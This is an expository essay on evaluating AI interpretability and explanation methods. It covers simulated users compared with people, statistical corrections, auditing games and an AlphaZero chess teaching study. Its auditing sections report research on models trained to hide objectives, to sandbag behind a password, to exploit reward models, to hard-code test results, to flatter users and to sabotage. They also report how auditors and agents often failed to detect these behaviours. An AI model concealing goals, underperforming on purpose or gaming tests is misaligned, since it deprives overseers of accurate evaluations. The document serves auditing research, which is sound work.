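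With a basic prompt, GPT-4o wrote about 88 words per message in the maths conversations, while people wrote about 16. The researchers then added a profile of each user, including message length and how the person gives feedback. In maths tutoring, this raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. In document writing, it raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated maths conversation cost $0.09, and one with a person cost $5.33.

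GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 and 0.89. Replacing the person's turns therefore lowered the agreement only a little in tutoring.

These results call for caution, partly because the researchers extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was supposed to imitate, and nobody has such a profile for a future user. The correlations also compare averages for 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant and a difficulty level or document type, so they are weak evidence about individuals. Even one person's result is hard to predict from another's. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same problem with the same assistant, and in 35.3% of these only one got the right answer. A correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so it would stay the same if a simulator rated every assistant two points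 too high.

Training simulators on real conversations can help. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators' ratings followed human ratings in Dou and colleagues' dataset more closely than prompted simulators' ratings did. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which Google researchers randomly assigned people shopping for clothes to a helpful or a deliberately unhelpful assistant. They then trained a simulator only on conversations with the helpful assistant and had it talk to the unhelpful one. The trained simulator became more frustrated, as people had, while a prompted simulator stayed polite and patient. A detector still recognised nearly all the simulated conversations, including those from the trained simulator.

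Evaluators could adapt this test by including a deliberately bad explainer. If simulated users seem to learn as much from it as from a good one, their scores can't be used to compare explainers.

None of these tasks involved explaining a model. Maths tutoring comes closest, but a maths problem has a known solution, which the simulator may already have learned. A machine concept may be unfamiliar to both the person and the simulator, so evidence from tutoring may not apply to explaining a model.

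### Medical advice with real and simulated users

In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reported a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about a patient with certain symptoms and had to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had language models play the participants:

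| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model named relevant conditions less often than the control group and chose the right action about equally often. The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, the models did not always get the information they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important details. Second, people did not always use the answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people included one in their final answers only about half as often. The second problem is especially important for evaluating explanations, because a transcript can contain the right explanation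 even if the person did not take it in.

The simulated users had much less trouble than real users, choosing the right action about as often as the models did alone. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did. Their results on a scenario only weakly predicted how often real users chose the right action, and did not predict how often real users named a relevant condition.

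The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may give better advice, but that would not by itself make simulated patients more like real ones.

### An audit of simulated reliance

Simulated users could also help measure whether people accept an AI's advice too readily. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu tested this in October 2026 against an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI's answers began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty.

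When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 90.1% of the time in college mathematics and 83.3% in law, a difference of 6.8 points. Wang and Hu calculated such differences for every pair of subjects at each level of certainty, 30 in all, and compared them with the simulators' differences:

| Prediction | Average error in the differences between subjects |
|---|---|
| Best simulator (Mistral Small) | 8.3 points |
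| Assuming no difference between subjects | 4.6 points |
| Estimated repeat with new people | 3.5 points |

The simulators estimated differences between subjects less accurately than an evaluator would have by assuming there were none. The best simulator also misestimated how often people relied on the AI by an average of 22.5 points.

Giving the simulators varied personas did not solve this. For one model, Phi-3.5, personas reduced the error in overall reliance from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. The prompt that Zhou and colleagues tried also improved one measure and worsened another.

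The audit covers only openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a leading model might do better. The estimate for repeating the study with people assumes each decision was independent, because the original study published only averages. Each simulated user made a single decision, without any conversation.

### Piloting, screening and replacing people

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using simulations to explore and using them to confirm a hypothesis. Exploration includes piloting a study before people take part. Simulated users might reveal an ambiguous instruction or a test question that anyone could answer without the explanation. The simulated users don't have to be realistic for this, because the researchers can read the transcript and check the problem themselves.

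In screening, simulators compare many versions of an explainer, and people test only the most promising ones. This works only if the simulators rank the versions roughly correctly. Dou and colleagues' results support screening for tutoring and writing, but Wang and Hu's show that it can fail when the real differences are small. Screening can also produce false alarms. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

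The details of a persona can also change which version wins. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated clients to compare two revisions of a contract. One revision was ahead by 17.25 percentage points when the clients had personas and behind by 15.50 when they didn't, although other changes to the prompt may have contributed. The paper presents such results as hypotheses to test with people. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

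The evidence does not support replacing people with language models when the claim is about people. Even a simulator that is accurate on average can distort a comparison. If it overestimates people's comprehension by 5 points with one explainer and underestimates it by 5 with another, its errors average zero, but its estimate of the difference between the explainers is off by 10 points.

### Correcting many simulations with a few people

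Researchers can combine the two sources instead. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on their use in economics, recommends collecting at least some real responses, so that simulated participants add to human ones without replacing them. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain a way to do this. A small number of people show how far the simulations are off, and the researchers correct the simulated average accordingly:

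estimate = simulated mean + average of (human score − simulated score) on matched cases

Suppose 5,000 simulated users talk to an explainer and average 80% on a comprehension test. A hundred people also talk to it and average 66%, while the simulated users matched to them average 78%. The average gap is 66 − 78 = −12 points, so the estimated average for people is 80 − 12 = 68%.

This is 2 points higher than the people's own average because the correction adjusts for the difficulty of the 100 cases. The simulated users matched to these people scored 2 points lower than simulated users in general, which suggests that the cases were slightly harder than usual.

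If the simulations are poor, the adjustment adds noise. Researchers can therefore give it a weight w:

estimate = human mean + w × (simulated mean − simulated mean on matched cases)

With w = 1 this is the formula above, and with w = 0 it ignores the simulations. *PPI++* (2023) shows how to choose the weight from the data so that, given enough data, the estimate is never less precise than one based on people alone. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out that the best weight is closely related to the correlation r between human and simulated scores. If the two sets of scores vary equally and simulations are plentiful, the best weight equals r. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would then give an estimate of 66 + 0.5 × 2 = 67%.

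With the best weight and ample simulations, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of 1 − r². This means that n people provide as much precision as

n / (1 − r²)

people would without simulations:

| Correlation between matched scores | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

In the calculation for Fichtel and colleagues' study, detecting a 5-point difference between two prompts required 161 people per group. A correlation of 0.5 between people's results and those of their matched simulated users would reduce this to about 121, and a correlation of 0.9 to about 31. These reductions assume ample simulated users, which matters at high correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 people would count as about 526 with ample simulated users, but as about 379 with only 1,000 in addition to the matched ones.

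The benefit also depends on the weight w. With w = 1 and equally variable scores, a correlation of 0.5 brings no benefit, and at 0.3 the estimate from 100 people would be only as precise as one from about 71 people without the model.

Actual gains are likely to be modest. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a related method, and the best setting in its case study gave precision comparable to having nearly 50% more participants. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.58. The 0.77 from Dou and colleagues doesn't apply because it was calculated from group averages, and the formula uses the correlation between individual scores.

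The correction also depends on how researchers choose the people. Song and colleagues require the matched cases to come from the same population as the rest. If only programmers take part, the gap measured on them is of little use for correcting results from simulated teachers. Researchers also must not tune the simulator on the same people, because it would then look more accurate than it is. To compare two explainers, they need to measure the gap separately for each, because the simulator may inflate one's score more than the other's.

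### Matching conversations that diverge

Matching a simulated user to a person is simple in a survey because both answer the same question. In a conversation, the two will soon receive different explanations, so researchers can't match them message by message, but they can match the starting point and the final test. The simulated user gets the person's background, goal and score on a test taken before the conversation, and talks to the same explainer under the same time limit or stopping rule. Both then answer the same questions about the model. The gap in the formula is the difference between their final scores.

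The profile must contain only what was known before the conversation. If it records that the person became confused in the third turn, the simulator can reproduce that confusion even if the explainer has written nothing confusing. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) calls this look-ahead bias. Including such details would also undermine the correction, because researchers can extract them only for people who have had the conversation. The matched simulated users would then have more informative profiles than the thousands of others, so the gap measured on the matched users would not apply to the rest.

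Chance also affects how a conversation develops. Running several simulated conversations for each profile and averaging the scores reduces this variation, which can raise the correlation with people's scores. The number of runs must be the same for matched and unmatched profiles. Averaging doesn't help if the simulated users already produce similar results that differ from people's, as they often did in the medical trial.

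Researchers can compare individual messages by giving the simulator the start of a real conversation and asking for the next message, as in the reconstruction of 998 messages described above. This shows whether the simulator reacts like a person at that point, but not where a whole simulated conversation would have led. The earlier turns all came from a real person, and when the simulator writes all of that person's messages, small differences in each one can add up to a different explanation.

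## Finding planted faults in a model against the clock

If an explanation method works, people who use it to debug a model should find or fix faults more often, or sooner, than people without it. Kim and colleagues consider end-task measures like this critical, even though simulated users can take over some of the evaluation. These measures also work when two people have entirely different conversations with an explainer, because an evaluator can still check whether each of them found the fault.

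The evaluator has to know what a model's fault is to check whether auditors have found it, so researchers often plant one. They train a model to behave in some undesirable way, hand it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and compare the auditors' conclusions with the truth. Researchers call the trained model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species, and they call the exercise an "auditing game".

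### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published an influential auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score its responses during training. A model with this objective exploits flaws in the scoring instead of giving the best answer. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

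The auditors had several techniques, including inspecting the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of how teams identified the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

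The game showed that auditors can uncover an objective even in a model trained to conceal it. But four attempts, three of them successful, are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

Four teams can show even less about any one tool. Suppose researchers give a tool to two of four teams, chosen at random, and only those two find the fault. No result could favour the tool more. But if the tool were useless and two teams succeeded anyway, they could be any of six possible pairs, so the result would still have a probability of 1/6. To detect a more realistic benefit, such as an increase in the success rate from 50% to 75%, the usual formula gives

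n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.25² ≈ 55

teams with the tool and another 55 without it. Teams also combine techniques, so it is hard to credit a success to one of them. What a small game can provide is a detailed account of how each team arrived at its answer, which may suggest tools worth testing on a larger scale.

### A game that the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, organised by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging.

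The red team trained the sandbagging models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers used the password to verify that a model still had the hidden ability: adding it had to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points. The other models were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits as a distraction, such as overusing double negatives.

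In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, a full working week for four people. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

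Taylor and colleagues' game included harmless models, unlike the game by Marks and colleagues. This matters because if every model has a fault, auditors lose nothing by being suspicious, and a method that makes people see problems everywhere can look effective. To win, Taylor and colleagues' blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

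After the game, the researchers tried more techniques, and some looked promising. But by then they knew which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues do not treat these results as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. They also give no detection rates for any method, because they had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game.

### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

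People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposed using AI agents instead, since an agent can start from the same state as often as researchers want.

The researchers had an agent play the game by Marks and colleagues, and it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. When they ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Part of such a gain comes from having more attempts. If four runs were independent, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), although someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the four. A comparison between tools therefore has to allow the same number of attempts with each.

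Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so its results may be unrepresentative. The agent also struggled in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps it might not help a human auditor. Results from simulated users might also fail to carry over to people.

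Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing software tests by hard-coding the expected results. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting the behaviour when asked, and made one model for each combination.

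The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had no time limit, but it could write at most 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a language model judged any of the guesses right. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and raw text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |
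| Chat and writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three techniques above, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

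The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes a varied set of prompts and returns all the results, so the agent doesn't have to write the prompts itself.

Tools that read or change the model's internal activity helped with only some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against disclosure. On models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. An evaluator who tested only the first kind of model would have recommended tools that slightly reduce success on others.

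These averages are precise for this set of models because there were many runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and the main results all come from one base model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because if a human auditor reported ten possible faults, someone else would have to find out which was real.

### Useful evidence that the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a judge rate how informative each tool's output was about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that scored well on this test did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

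The agent sometimes did not use the tool, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, it never tried it. In other cases, the tool distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model claim to have faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

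The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to draw the conclusion. For the model that hard-coded test results, a sparse autoencoder found a concept about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The same kind of tool helped much more with a model biased against AI regulation. It pointed the agent towards AI policy, and the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone.

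People showed a similar gap in the medical trial described above, where they often left out a relevant condition the model had mentioned. Evaluators therefore need to test the person and the tool together. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, but more capable agents will not make people better at using the same tools.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person worked with an auditing agent to investigate five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The task was easier than Taylor and colleagues' game because the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing. We also can't tell from one person and five models how much the agent contributed.

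Most auditing games are an unusually harsh test of conversational explanation because the model being questioned has learned to hide the answer. Kim and colleagues recommend inspective methods in that situation. A fairer test would use a fault that the model does not hide. For example, researchers could train a model to misread dates in one format, let people question it about its mistakes, and measure how long they take to identify the cause.

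### Timing people who never find the fault

A time limit makes the results harder to average, because some people will not find the fault before it runs out. Suppose four people use tool A and four others use tool B, with a limit of 60 minutes:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 20 min | 30 min | not found | not found |
| Tool B | 30 min | 35 min | 40 min | 45 min |

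If the evaluator averages only the successful attempts, tool A appears much faster:

A: (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 minutes
B: (30 + 35 + 40 + 45) / 4 = 37.5 minutes

But this ignores half of the people who used tool A. If failures count as 60 minutes, the order reverses:

A: (20 + 30 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 42.5 minutes
B: 37.5 minutes

The second calculation is better because it includes everyone, but 60 minutes is only a lower bound on the time the two people who failed would have needed. Statisticians call such times censored. The 42.5-minute average therefore measures how long people searched within the first hour, and it underestimates how long they would need to find the fault.

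The time limit also affects which tool wins. With a limit of 40 minutes, A would win, averaging 32.5 minutes to B's 36.25. At 50 minutes they would tie at 37.5, and with any longer limit up to 60 minutes B would win. An evaluator should therefore set the limit before seeing the results, preferably based on how much time people would have in practice.

It is also more informative to report how many people had found the fault at several points in time. After 30 minutes, two of the four people with tool A had found it, compared with one of the four with tool B. After 45 minutes, it was two against four. Tool A might suit some people or some approaches very well and be useless for others, and a single average would hide this. (With only four people per tool, of course, the difference could also be due to chance.)

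The evaluation also needs a rule for wrong answers, since someone who confidently names the wrong fault after ten minutes should not be scored as finding the planted one in ten minutes. The evaluator could count the answer as a failure, or tell the person it is wrong and keep the clock running. Telling them gives away information, so the evaluator has to do so in the same way for both tools. The clock should also include time spent talking to the explainer, because a long conversation can use up whatever time its answers save.

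### Felt and measured speed

People can be badly wrong about whether a tool saved them time, so asking them is easier than timing them but less reliable. The best-known evidence comes from a randomized trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, though the trial tested AI coding tools rather than explanations.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. They measured the effect as

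S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

The measured result also relied on the developers' own reports of how long each task took. But random assignment let the researchers compare tasks done with AI to similar tasks the developers had actually done without it. When the developers estimated how much time AI had saved, they had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it.

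The slowdown itself is no longer a good guide to coding tools. In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took 18% less time for ten developers from the original trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also made people more selective. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

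In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from using AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. METR has other tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

METR's pilot study from November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems because participants couldn't hold back tasks and didn't have to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

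To compare two explainers, an evaluator could give everyone the same faulty model and randomly assign each person one of the explainers. If the task allows partial progress, such as finding several faults, the evaluator can measure how long people with one explainer take to match what people with the other achieve in the full time. This measure includes results from people who don't finish. But the comparison can show only which explainer is better. To find out whether either one helps or harms performance, the evaluator also needs a group without an explainer.

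### Does a better model show better understanding?

End-task measures can also measure something other than understanding. In the "improve" case, a conversation is supposed to help someone make the model better, and the score is how much the model improves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this is "just measuring model improvement", and that methods unrelated to interpretability might improve the model as much or more.

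In Taylor and colleagues' game, for example, training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question restored their full performance every time. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the blue team could not reliably tell from the improvement which models had been sandbagging. A developer could have repaired the models this way without learning what was wrong with them. If methods were scored only on improvement, this training would beat an explainer that took an hour to help the developer find the cause.

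Kim and colleagues reply that an explainer's proactive assistance can be added to any other method. This suggests it would be better to compare the other method with and without the explainer. Suppose that retraining alone fixes 40 of 50 errors, and that developers who also talk to the explainer choose better training examples and fix 44. The explainer's relevant benefit is then four additional fixes, regardless of how many errors it could help to fix without retraining.

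This answers the practical part of the objection, but it does not show that the developers understood the model. They may have copied a suggestion from the explainer without knowing why it worked. Finding a fault is better evidence of understanding than fixing one, because the person has to state what is wrong. An evaluator can also ask the person to predict where else the fault will appear, which turns the end task into a test of simulatability.

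People may diagnose a fault correctly with little help from the tool. *Would this change your answer?* looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An auditing experiment therefore needs a control group that gets the same time, ordinary AI assistance and everything else except the tool's explanation.

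### How planted faults differ from natural ones

An explanation method that finds planted faults is useful only if it also finds faults that arise unintentionally. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the same quirk should then come from the planting method.

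One tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On average, it led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time for models made by distillation, in which a clean model is trained on the outputs of one that already has the quirk. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how natural faults arise, than when they had added them at the end.

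The ranking of the seven methods changed from quirk to quirk, so no method always gave the hardest test. Mixing in unrelated training data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways and reporting how strongly each model shows its quirk. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the differences may not be the same in larger ones.

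*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted faults in medical question-answering models and proposed checks for how realistic such models are. Results on these checks correlated with how easy the models were to audit, but this does not show that realism affects audit results. The paper also warns that researchers could optimise for the checks without making the faults more natural.

The most direct evidence comes from *Would this change your answer?*, which studied faults that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum, which had a misleadingly named parameter, "max". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

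The researchers ran many such experiments and asked a language model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would affect the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the original conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here, even after an AI agent had spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for them.

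The paper's explanation for the difference is that a planted quirk often appears in a model's internal activity as a concept unrelated to the current prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt itself, such as parameter names. The tools generally picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

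Experiments like these give evaluators an answer key for natural faults, for about $1 to $2 per investigation. Evaluators could give people a real mistake and an explainer, and test whether they can predict which change to the prompt will prevent the mistake. Participants must not be able to run the experiment during the test, because it would give them the answer. This restriction makes the test less realistic, since a developer with access to the model could try the change directly. Explanations are most valuable for questions that no simple experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, but evaluators have no comparable answer key for those questions.

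## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what people should find, but nobody can specify this in advance for something a machine does better than any person. It also isn't obvious that people can learn such a skill at all. The clearest test so far comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and in 24 of 51 new positions after it.

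AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores promising continuations. Chess players have long used programs to check particular moves. Schut and colleagues, including Been Kim, looked for more general ideas behind AlphaZero's play that human players might lack.

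The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves without explanations in words or a conversation, so the study did not test agentic interpretability. But the same kind of test would also work after a conversation.

### Finding a concept in the network

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a list with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results shows how strongly the concept is present.

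To find a vector, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that its search had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the worse one. The vector v then has to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

so the concept is at least as strong throughout the good plan as in the bad one. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Suppose that a layer has only three activations, which are 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 4, 1 and 1 in the worse line. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the chosen line and 1 for the worse one, so it qualifies. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 2 and 4, so it doesn't. In a real layer with thousands of activations, a great many vectors would qualify. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for one with few non-zero entries, and added more of the worse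 lines to narrow the choice.

They also searched where unfamiliar ideas seemed most likely. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move, and concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent dimensions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

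### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors were no use for teaching because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers removed these vectors with two filters.

The teachability filter checked whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished program in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned the concept more slowly. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

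The novelty filter checks whether AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept vector from k basic patterns of network activity, first using patterns from human games and then patterns from AlphaZero's:

novelty = (error with human patterns) − (error with AlphaZero's patterns)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the filters kept about 1.75% of the original concepts (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.0175).

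Neither filter involved people. A positive novelty score shows only that AlphaZero's network represents an idea more naturally with patterns from its own games, so a grandmaster may already know the idea. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, cautions that an AI student may differ from a human one. The student here was an earlier version of its teacher, so it might easily learn a pattern that people can't, much as the reader simulators described above could use explanations that didn't help people. The filter may also have discarded ideas that a grandmaster would have understood at once. The study can't show how often that happened, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed.

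### Puzzles before and after the lesson

The experiment had three phases, which the grandmasters completed at home:

1. They spent about two hours solving puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. They spent about an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. They spent about two hours solving new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, which let the researchers test 13 in total.

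| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gave only percentages. Its 44% for the fourth grandmaster's final score corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles, whereas the published article gives 7 of 15. The discrepancy hardly affects the total, which would be 24 of 52, or 46%, with the preprint's figure.

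All four grandmasters improved, and the overall gain was 22 percentage points. The results on the puzzles were not independent, because they came from only four players and 13 concepts. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points.

Schut and colleagues therefore also analysed the results by concept. The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and the least variable set that fits the description is five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Its standard deviation is 1.14, which gives a standard error of

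1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32

The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the 7 implied by the published figures. It could still be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02 at best), but the evidence is much weaker than it appears. A cruder test counts gains and losses and ignores their size. If the two were equally likely, ten concepts would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

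The puzzles differed before and after the lesson, but the researchers assigned them to the two phases at random, so the later ones were not systematically easier. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, a few easy ones could still have affected the scores. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

### The missing control group

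Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions might reject the obvious move more often, and so find AlphaZero's move without understanding why it is good. The researchers consider this less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves, but they had no control group to check.

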